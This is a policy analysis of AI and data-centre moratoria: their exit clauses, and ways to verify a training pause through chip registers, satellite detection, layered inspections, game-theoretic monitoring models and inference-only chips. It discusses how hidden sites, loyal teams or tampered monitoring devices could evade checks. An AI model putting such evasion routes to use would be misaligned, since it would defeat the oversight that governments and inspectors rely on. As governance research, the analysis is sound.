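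Hochul's condition could make the pause too long or too short. The pause lasts until officials finish the study, even if that takes three years. If they finish promptly, it ends whether or not New York has any new rules, because the agencies only have to consider whether new rules are needed, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline*. The state has at least produced that outline, which is meant to help towns bargain with developers over local hiring, infrastructure and community funds.

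The legislature passed a stricter bill in June, with a lower threshold of 20 megawatts and a fixed end. The New York State Senate's text, S. 10642, would bar the state from issuing permits to large data centres for one year after that part of the bill took effect. It also gives officials up to 18 months from enactment to publish their final environmental report. If the bar took effect on enactment, it could end six months before the report meant to inform what came next.

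That mismatch would do less damage than it would have done in California, because the bill's main safeguards are permanent and don't depend on the report. Data centre developers would have to hold a public hearing at least three months before getting a permit and pay for programmes in the host towns. Utilities would have to put large data centres in a separate customer class so that households do not bear their costs.

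An earlier New York State Senate bill, S. 9144, would have forbidden new permits until 90 days after the environmental department issued its regulations and the utility commission took its own required steps. The pause could not have expired before the rules were in place or ended with a study that produced none, and developers would have had three months' notice. But if the department had never finished its regulations, the pause would have become a ban.

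The stricter bill was still on its way to Hochul's desk on 2 December (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, 2026). She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it (WXXI News, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026).

### Maine, Texas and New Mexico

Maine nearly acted before New York. In April its legislature passed LD 307, which would have stopped permits for data centres larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027 while a new council studied their effects and recommended rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Janet Mills supported a pause but vetoed the bill on 24 April. She said she would have signed it if it had exempted a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in Jay that had supplied an estimated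 22 percent of the town's tax base, according to the Office of the Maine Governor's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*.

Mills promised to set up the council by executive order, so Maine still gets the study but not the pause. The bill's sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs, said in WSHU's *'Incredibly disappointed'* (2026) that ordinary legislation introduced next year could not take effect until November 2027, the month in which the pause would have ended. Developers now have until then to get permits under the old rules, because legislators and the governor could not agree about one project.

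Texas made the end of its pause on data centres depend on a condition that nobody had defined. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid, and barred any of them from going ahead until the audit was complete. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) put the requests at about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to hold its permits until the grid operator, ERCOT, "completes its review".

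In mid-November the regulator started processing permits again, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information on how the projects would affect communities. ERCOT had answers from 93 percent of 465 projects but did not plan to report its findings until 10 December, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reported that at least one permit had already been issued, for a $24 billion SpaceX project. "Completes its review" can mean collecting the answers or publishing the findings. Abbott's office took it to mean collecting the answers, so permits restarted before the public could read the results.

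Abbott had lost his re-election race by then. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised a new pause until legislators pass stricter laws. Texas developers may therefore face a halt, a restart and another halt within about six months, which is close to what Villasenor feared.

New Mexico's legislators are still debating how long a pause should last, perhaps 18 months, and what rules should follow it. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to order a pause on her first day and keep it until safeguards are in place. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that Representative Micaela Lara Cadena, who proposed a moratorium in July, suspects some of her new allies of joining the effort in order to weaken it, since they helped bring a very large data centre to the state. If a pause ends as soon as rules exist, weak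 rules are enough to end it, and the companies waiting to build have every reason to lobby for them.

### Local pauses

Cities and counties have gone much further than states. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 116 municipal moratoria by the end of June. According to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), experienced local officials pass a temporary halt while they decide how to regulate, partly because they expect courts to strike down a permanent ban on data centres as an unlawful exclusion of a lawful land use. There are few rulings on data centres so far, but in 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically oblige the government to compensate landowners. It also suggested that courts should view any moratorium longer than a year with special scepticism.

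Local pauses are short. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide from a research group critical of the AI industry, recommends at least 180 days so that residents have time to take part. Coweta County, Georgia, chose 180 days. Groton, Connecticut, halted data centres larger than 5,000 square feet for a year, then banned those above 12,500.

Denton, Texas, approved a data centre moratorium of only 90 days in early December and intends to use that time to rewrite its ordinances. Nearby Fort Worth studied the issue first. A city commission spent months on data centres and delivered 19 recommendations, including limits on noise and cooling systems that reuse their water, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. The city is only now considering a 90-day pause. Studying first seems better when the danger is not immediate, because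 the pause then only has to last long enough to pass rules already worked out.

The best example of a pause that led to a working rule is that of the utility AEP Ohio. It stopped accepting new data centre connections in March 2023 because the transmission lines in central Ohio could not carry all the power developers were requesting. The moratorium lasted until July 2025, according to AI Now Institute, and ended when state regulators approved special terms for large data centres. These data centres now have to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to about 13. The pause could only hold demand back, but the new rule removed much of it because developers with speculative projects no longer found it worthwhile to keep a place in the queue.

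### The federal bill with no end date

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national halt, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The U.S. Senate text covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts with the dense server racks or liquid cooling that AI chips usually need. Construction and upgrades at these sites could not "commence or proceed" after enactment, so half-finished projects would also have to stop.

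Two things would have to happen before construction could resume. Congress would have to enact laws that ensure a long list of results, and one of those laws would have to end the moratorium in express words. The list includes:

- federal approval of AI products before their release;
- policies to prevent AI from displacing workers, and to share the industry's wealth with the public;
- no increase in consumers' electricity bills, and no harm to the environment, from new data centres;
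- a right for affected communities to reject a data centre;
- no government subsidies, and union jobs with strong labour standards.

The first requirement is unworkable as a test because nobody could certify that a law "ensures" that AI will not displace workers. The second largely solves this problem, since everyone would know whether Congress had passed the words. But it also makes the list legally unnecessary. A later Congress could end the moratorium by ordinary statute without meeting any of the conditions, because one Congress cannot bind the next. The list works as a statement of what the sponsors want in return for restarting.

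This has some logic as a bargaining position. The largest technology companies would badly want to build again, so they would have a reason to support laws that they now resist. But the pause is close to a ban, because Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, and the bill requires one plus major changes in labour, energy and tax policy. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act needs only a staffed department with clear rules to end.

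The bill would at least produce information during the pause. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre's energy, water, emissions, noise and jobs, and could use subpoenas and inspections to check the figures.

### What the time is for

In Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West argue that communities resist data centres partly because companies withhold the relevant data, so researchers' estimates of the harm vary widely and people become suspicious. A moratorium doesn't by itself correct this, reduce the demand for computing or stop projects already under way. For it to work, they argue, officials must use the time to gather data, make companies more open, and bring legislators, industry and residents together. Otherwise the protests are likely to continue.

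Turner Lee and West also want lasting protections, such as reporting or auditing requirements, agreements on benefits for host communities, and enforceable limits on what other customers pay for electricity. They oppose longer bans, which they think could damage the digital economy.

The Texas case supports their view, since officials there collected the data and then let permits resume without sharing it. But their minimum test only requires activities, so a government could pass it by gathering data and holding town halls for a year without deciding anything. AEP Ohio's pause worked because it ended in a numerical rule. A stricter version of their test would name the documents that officials must publish by the end of the pause.

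The Cato Institute rejects pauses on data centre construction. It calls them a sledgehammer that leaves the underlying problems of energy policy untouched, and argues that demand for data centres was growing before the AI boom and that they have many other uses. It regards a federal halt as an extraordinary intrusion into local land-use decisions. It also considers the claims about electricity prices vastly overblown, citing studies that do not clearly attribute higher prices to data centres. But a more recent Cornell University study in *Nature Energy*, as described by CBS News, found that data centres raised wholesale power prices and that poorer rural households bore the heaviest burden.

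Moratoria also face an objection from the left. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* argues that a moratorium will worsen the concentration of wealth it is supposed to stop, and calls for democratic oversight of AI instead. The worry is reasonable, because a halt on new buildings protects companies that already own large ones from newcomers. Developers can also avoid a local pause by moving to a neighboring jurisdiction. The AI Now Institute gives the example of a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affects the same air and water.

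These arguments are stronger against a long halt than against a short one that ends in rules. A six-month delay gives competitors little lasting advantage, and a developer who then faces one clear set of requirements may be better off than one who has to fight each town separately.

### Writing the exit clause

The hardest choice for a drafter is what should happen if the pause reaches its final date before the safeguards are ready. Supporters who wanted time to build the safeguards may accept a lapse or one extension, but those who wanted to keep a dangerous system from existing will not. No wording satisfies both groups, and a clause that doesn't settle this postpones the dispute until the deadline, which is the worst time to have it.

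A pause on frontier training might end 90 days after a regulator has published final rules and certified that its inspectors are at work. If that had not happened within 24 months, Congress would have to consider the regulator's public report and vote on a single extension of up to a year. If Congress rejected the extension or failed to vote, training would resume under interim rules that the regulator had written in the first six months. That default favours people who want to resume, and someone more worried about extinction would keep the halt in place instead. The figures are illustrative, but 24 months is about how long the first recombinant DNA guidelines took.

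A well-made exit clause contains the following:

1. A condition that an outsider can check. "The regulator has published final rules on X" is better than "the review is complete" or "AI is safe".
2. A minimum content for those rules, so that a token regulation does not end the pause.
3. A named official or body that decides whether developers have met the condition, with a deadline, published reasons and a right of appeal to a court.
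4. A work plan with dates, staff and money, which starts when the pause does. The last report has to be due before the pause can end.
5. A final date, with a stated result if nobody acts by then.
6. A limit on extensions, including who votes, how long each can last and what evidence they need to see first.
7. A route for exceptions, such as urgent safety repairs, with a public record of each one. The clause should also settle what happens to projects already under way.
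8. A restart in stages, with the lowest risks first and enough notice for companies to prepare. Otherwise everyone who has stored up chips, data or permit applications will move on the same day.
9. A schedule for updating any compute threshold while the pause lasts, to keep up with better algorithms.
10. A trigger for stopping again, so that officials who find a new danger after the restart don't have to begin from nothing.

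## Checking that a pause is kept

In a 2023 Brookings commentary, John Villasenor argued that companies could quietly ignore a pause. He wrote that the US government was not going to raid companies suspected of unauthorised training, and that it had neither the people nor the technology to check compliance across the country. Companies and universities would have to certify that they were following the rules, and officials would have no easy way to work out which ones to ask. He thought violations would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless a whistleblower came forward.

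Villasenor contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. Uranium and centrifuges are scarce, hard to work with and useful for very little else, so an inspector who finds them has evidence of a possible weapons program. AI runs on data and computing power, which are easy to get and have many lawful uses.

He was right about data and the lawful uses but wrong about computing power on the scale that frontier models need. Several researchers have since worked out how inspectors could use that fact.

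### Why a frontier training run is hard to hide

William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that OpenAI needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, at a site larger than Central Park. Buying that much equipment also leaves tax records. Fithian told Nautilus that a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment will certainly tell the tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose a large tax saving.

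Very few companies can make the chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the bottlenecks. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the step that packages them with memory, and only three firms make the memory.

Epoch AI, a research group with no power to compel answers, used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78 percent) to the companies that own them. This suggests that officials would have less trouble listing the companies to question than Villasenor thought.

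The data centres are harder to find. Epoch AI has located sites that hold 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Satellite images can reliably be used to identify data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of that size. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Smaller data centres look much like other commercial buildings.

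How much this matters depends on the threshold. An H100 is about as fast as the chip in the earlier calculation of thresholds, so at the same utilisation 10,000 of them would take the following times:

| Size of training run | Time at a site with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 3 days |
| 10^25 operations | 29 days |
| 10^26 operations | 9½ months |
| 10^27 operations | 8 years |

If a pause forbids only training runs of 10^27 operations or more, closer to the scale of today's largest runs, inspectors would have years to find a site that satellites had missed. Under the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, they would have a month. Lower thresholds cover more of the dangerous models but are much harder to check.

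Koopmanschap and Barten note that the 10,000-chip limit comes from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they warn that nobody could entirely rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government deliberately concealed it.

### From a register of chips to an inspection

Inspectors need to check what chips are being used for as well as where they are. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt large training runs. They compare it to income tax, where the law defines what people owe, employers withhold most of it in advance, and auditors later look for unpaid tax. Similarly, governments would set a limit on computation, use licences and customer checks to prevent most violations, and audit the records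 afterwards.

Every owner of the relevant chips would first register how many it has and where they are. Sellers would check who their customers are, as banks do, and keep a record of each chip from the factory to the data centre. Officials could then compare what buyers have registered with the sellers' records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that existing export controls assume it is possible to check who uses a chip after its sale, and whether it has moved through a third country, but provide no way to do so.

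Inspectors would then count the chips and look for any missing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for, after allowing for owners whom further work could probably identify. That is only 5 percent of the total, but about ten times as many as Fithian thinks OpenAI used for Astra. Counting 95 percent of the chips is therefore not enough if one organisation holds most of the rest.

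The AI researcher David Krueger is more optimistic. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) cites an analysis he wrote with colleagues, according to which governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. That would leave about 20,000 chips unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as the ones OpenAI used, they would need 20 to 30 months to repeat Astra's training, even if one group held them all. Krueger campaigns for an indefinite moratorium, and no government has yet tried to reach his figure. Whether an inspector can prove that nobody is training a frontier model depends largely on which of these estimates is more accurate.

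New chips are easier to count because few factories make them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists the main checks: watching for the construction of new factories, inspecting existing ones, controlling their equipment and materials, and using satellite images and electricity records to confirm that a closed factory stays closed.

The next step is to audit the data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which inspectors have continuing access to the chips, tamper-proof cameras record the site, and instruments measure power use and network traffic. If these checks left doubt, inspectors would have the chips switched off and confirm that they stayed off. Switching them off is reliable even if the more sophisticated methods fail, but it also stops the chips' lawful work.

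Inspections to check that a pause is kept would have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any facility in a member state at short notice, and the state cannot refuse, although no member has ever requested such a visit.

### Six layers of checks on a training run

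The last technical step is to monitor the training runs themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, but only with monitoring. A developer would declare what it planned to train and how. Inspectors would then have to establish whether the developer had done what it declared and nothing else.

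Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this into four tasks. Inspectors check that the developer produced the model as claimed, that its safety tests really gave the reported results, that the declared work accounts for everything the known data centres did, and that no hidden data centres exist. The researchers, most of them at the RAND Corporation, propose six layers of verification:

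| Layer | What it detects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Differences between the work a chip logged and the work its owner declared | Inspectors have to trust the chip's supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps, devices that intercept data passing between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
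| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Computation that is missing from the declaration | Inspectors need their own trusted computers to analyse the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about, including a secret site | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between different people's accounts | Some people lie well |
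| National intelligence | Secret sites and projects | Other countries cannot easily confirm what an agency reports |

Inspectors repeat part of the declared work on computers they trust and see whether they get the same result. They also use power sensors to estimate how much computation the data centre did in total. If the declared work is genuine and accounts for the whole total, the chips had no spare time for a secret job.

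Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance alone, and that together the layers would provide a lot of redundancy. But redundancy depends on the layers failing separately, and they are less independent than this suggests. Whistleblower programmes and interviews rely on the same employees, so a small, loyal team could defeat both. Taps and sensors cannot monitor chips that inspectors have never found, so finding hidden sites would mainly be a job for informants and intelligence agencies.

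The layers that depend on people could start soonest. The technical ones still need a lot of work, and Baker and colleagues expect people to be able to get around them until researchers solve problems such as proving that a chip matches its published design. They also warn that the checks could expose trade secrets or concentrate power. One safeguard they propose applies to monitoring devices that can also take actions, such as a shutdown, and requires several parties to approve each action.

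### Rewards and penalties

Villasenor mentioned whistleblowers as the one exception to his argument, but governments can do a lot to encourage them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would add secure and anonymous channels, protection against retaliation, and perhaps asylum for the whistleblower's family.

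According to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill, would allow fines of up to $20 million a day. If a pause carried the same penalty, a 30-day violation could cost a company $600 million, and an informant on the commission's terms would receive between $60 million and $180 million. Few companies could be sure that nobody on a large project would report a violation for that much money.

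Fines may still not deter a company that expects an enormous return. At $20 million a day, a year of violations costs $7.3 billion, which some executives might consider a reasonable price for a decisive lead. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore include seizing chips among the penalties, which takes away the means to continue. The Sanders–Casar bill adds prison sentences and the loss of the company's charter.

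A country cannot enforce a pause on another country with fines or arrests. If China or the United States found that the other was secretly training a model, its main response would be to end its own pause, which helps only if it finds out in time.

### A clock on every agreement

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much time there would be to detect and respond to a violation. Gan imagines two countries that pause together, one of them about six months ahead. The country behind then secretly resumes work, and the leader has to discover this and respond before the other country catches up.

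The basic formula for the catch-up time, T, has three variables. G is the gap in capability when the pause starts. It is measured on a scale from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's own research adds an amount a to its capability each month. It also learns from the leader's existing work, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. Then

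T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

The follower needs longer than six months to catch up because there is less to copy as it gets closer, so it has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. Suppose δ is 0.132 and copying initially contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research (δG/a = 3.9), values that match a six-month lead. The follower then takes ln(1 + 3.9) / 0.132 ≈ 12 months to catch up.

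Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that, because of diminishing returns, research speed doubles every 12. After a year, a has doubled and δG/a has fallen to 1.95, so the catch-up time is ln(2.95)/0.132, or about 8.2 months. After two years it is about 5.1. Gan's full model, in which the secret programme also speeds up, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months. After two years, neither country has broken the agreement and the gap is the same as on the first day, but the leader has less than half as much time to respond.

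A shorter window requires closer monitoring. If monitoring would produce m findings a month against a cheating country, the chance of catching it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when m is at least

ln((3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)) / w = 0.383/w.

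Monitoring also costs each country 27 × m. Since cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, neither will pay for m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The agreement can last only while the amount of monitoring it needs stays below the amount the countries will pay for:

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
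| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 24, deterring a secret programme reduces the payoff by 27 × 0.0667 = 1.80, to 0.70, which is less than the 1.0 that each country gets from racing. The two payoffs are equal at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months.

That date depends heavily on Gan's illustrative numbers. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost means the agreement never starts. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after a finding, the date falls to month 10.9. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement works at the original monitoring cost. The countries can also gain time by doing the same safety research and letting inspectors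 verify it, which makes cooperation more valuable and moves the date to month 25.5.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the date, because continued growth in computing power shortens the window whatever payoffs the countries have. But Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as a rival overtakes its paused models. In his main example, the leader would restart on schedule at month 36 and still reach the top of the scale first. If only reaching the top matters, a secret programme by the follower achieves much less.

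Deterrence is also a low standard. At the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter cheating, a secret programme still has a 68 percent chance of going unnoticed until it is too late. The 32 percent chance of being caught in time is just enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a government that feared extinction would want much better odds. Cutting a secret programme's chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take monitoring six times as intensive, more than three times the level either country in the model would pay for.

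### Chips that cannot practically train

The "hardwired pause" would slow Gan's clock by limiting the growth of computing power available for training. Krueger, Fithian and more than 20 other researchers published the proposal as a working paper in early October 2026. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips only for inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question.

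Training requires some operations that inference does not, so a designer can restrict those operations and make the chip better at running models. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and another co-author, told Nautilus that the chips could also be set up to run only approved models. Krueger points out that such a chip would not help anyone advance the frontier, even if somebody stole it or smuggled it abroad.

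The Canadian company Taalas already makes an extreme version, a chip with one model's weights permanently built in, which runs that model faster and more cheaply. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* reports that analysts consider inflexibility the chip's main drawback, since it becomes obsolete along with the model. That would matter much less during a pause on new frontier models.

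Governments would make the change in stages. They would stop production of training-capable chips, register the existing ones and monitor their use. As factories made more inference-only chips, the old ones would go out of service, although some might remain in internationally governed centres for scientific work. The authors think governments could enforce this because the supply chain is narrow. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of them, including the economist Barry Eichengreen, note that one of ASML's most advanced machines travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

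With a fixed stock of training chips, the follower's own research speed (a in Gan's formula) would not rise from added chips, so the catch-up time would shrink much more slowly. Besides serving as a way of inspecting, the hardwired pause therefore reduces the amount of inspection an agreement needs later.

Inference-only chips would not help much at the beginning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates them as moderately feasible within one to four years, and warns that people could easily repurpose some of today's inference chips for training. Until better designs are available in quantity, the pause would depend on monitoring the old chips with tools that Fithian admits are still in development. He argues that crude tools are enough to notice a violation involving 100,000 chips, which is reasonable if the register is nearly complete.

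Inference-only chips also don't prevent a model from performing better by using more computation while it runs. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), that computation is sometimes comparable to a small training run. Restricting the chips to approved models would limit these gains, but the regulator would have to test each model with far more computation than an ordinary user would use.

The proposed length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed kept halving every eight months, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about three chips ten years from now. A ten-year pause that relies on counting chips therefore also has to slow research that reduces the number of chips needed.

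The proposal assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can be sure the other will too. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for some time, though not for the full ten years, and might encourage China to follow. The necessary agreement does not exist, and both governments have so far refused to slow AI development through regulation.

### Research and small-scale work

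Research is much harder to check than training. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. That is more than most people own, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world, so Villasenor's objection is still correct on this point.

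Inspectors have some advantages. Ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers need a bigger, more visible cluster to confirm a result. Scher also estimates that the people who can advance the frontier number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for officials to identify many of them. Most researchers would probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses informally that total effort would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its previous level.

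That guess makes a great difference to a long pause. If efficiency improved in proportion to research effort, cutting effort to 10 percent would stretch the halving time from eight months to 80. Over ten years, the computation needed for a given ability would then fall by a factor of about three instead of 33,000. Progress might slow by less than that, because many researchers duplicate each other's work and the few who continued might be the most determined. Even so, a pause with weak controls on research would probably last much longer than one with none.

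Scher lists 28 possible measures. Those for secret projects include whistleblower rewards, intelligence work, interviews and international search warrants. Organisations with the skills to break the rules, such as OpenAI, would have to declare themselves and accept resident auditors. AI tools would scan their code for forbidden work and report only findings relevant to the rules. Other measures would monitor what known chips are doing, or stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28 aim only to make violations less likely, not to check for them. For instance, leaders would declare publicly that being ordered to join a secret project is no excuse for taking part.

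Several proposed checks would be very intrusive. Scher includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers, lie detector tests, and official review of some research before publication. Scientists have not shown that lie detectors are reliable for screening staff, and in the United States the review of research would raise a direct First Amendment problem.

A more basic difficulty is that Scher leaves open which research an agreement should forbid. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that without a clear rule, an inspector has no standard to apply. The inspector might have to judge whether a paper on faster computer memory also helps build more capable AI.

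AI systems are likely to do a growing share of AI research themselves, and Scher thinks this could make checking harder or easier. Systems that do research are easy to copy and hard to find, especially if they can run on ordinary computers. But few people would object to software that recorded everything such a system did.

### Whether the ability to check is shrinking

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. Barnett, a colleague of Scher's, examines how this might happen and judges how easily each development could be undone:

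| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new methods that need far less computation; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | Chips in too many hands to track; chip production in too many places; methods for training across many small sites; society's dependence on AI |
| Possible | Successful tampering with monitoring devices; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

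The strongest argument for pausing sooner is that, as algorithms improve, each year without a pause makes a later one harder to check, even if the number of chips in the world stays the same. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years, which is close to the smallest site that satellites reliably find. At the highest rate, it would take about 28.

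Barnett is concerned about dangerous models because a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if a developer deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to a rival government that no copies remained. Inspectors would then have to watch every small cluster that could run the model, so a pause is far easier to check if it begins before such a model exists.

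Chip production is less worrying. Barnett thinks new chips are easier to track than those already sold, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that for some years nobody will be able to build a secret factory for frontier chips. Better monitoring devices could also make known data centres easier to check. Governments may therefore get better at tracking chips even as the number of chips someone has becomes a less reliable sign of whether they can build a dangerous model.

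Nobody can predict when the last opportunity to act will pass, so Barnett recommends acting early on measures that cost little. A register of new chip sales is a good candidate because it does not commit a government to a pause, and because officials will struggle to trace chips already sold without a record.

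## Layers of oversight within a country

Even if inspectors know where every chip is, they can't tell whether a finished model is safe to release. Other bodies have to judge that, and their work would continue after a pause ended. In the United States, six layers could share this work: the company's own safety policy, outside auditors, a technical standards body, a licensing authority, the states and the courts.

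### What each layer can catch

| Layer | What it does | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety policy | Sets the company's own tests and limits | A dangerous ability that appears during training | Problems that the company has a reason not to find |
| Outside audit | Examines the company's tests, records and staff | Broken promises and careless testing | Anything the company conceals |
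| Technical standards body | Defines which tests and safeguards are good enough | Companies that set themselves easy tests | Dangers that emerged after the last update |
| Licensing authority | Permits or refuses a release | A model that a company wants to sell despite bad results | Models that nobody submits |
| State law | Adds duties and lets state officials sue | Problems that federal officials neglect | Activity outside the state |
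| Courts | Award damages, order halts and review officials' decisions | Harm to particular people, and abuse of power by regulators | Most harm that has not happened yet |

The layers act at different times. A company can test a model while training it, months before anyone outside knows it exists. Auditors usually examine it later, a licensing authority decides just before release, and a court mostly acts after somebody has suffered harm. If the company misses a flaw during training, the model may do damage before anyone outside the company has examined it.

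Auditors can check whether a company followed its safety policy or whether the policy was adequate. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) assigns these checks to different reviewers. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to check its compliance. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. A company that followed a weak framework would pass the compliance check, so only the assessment of adequacy could catch the weakness.

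### Why critics distrust the voluntary layers

A company's safety policy is the quickest layer to set up and the easiest to change. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as serious efforts that share the limitation of being internal. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides how much to disclose.

Anthropic's policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, a decision that critics cited against the company in November, according to The Next Web. Anthropic didn't need a regulator's approval for the change. Dropping the promise doesn't prove bad faith, given the pressure to keep up with rivals. But a promise that depends on what rivals do is least reliable when competition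 is closest, which is when a pause would matter most.

Amodei now argues for compulsory rules on similar grounds. In a proposal of 30 November, he wrote that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic's own record is some of the better evidence for his view. He wants government agencies or licensed third parties to carry out mandatory tests, and companies to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them.

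The Joint Commitment that company heads signed with President Trump, dated 29 September 2026, has the same weakness at the level of the whole industry. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, has criticised this approach in two Brookings articles. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026) is concerned with getting laboratories to make decisions in the public interest. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), written after the signing, objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Wheeler had already written that "Power does not regulate itself" in an earlier article on the administration's AI policy framework.

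His objection also applies to the accord's audits. According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A company that chooses both its auditor and the scope of the audit can leave out whatever it doesn't want examined, such as its internal use of a model.

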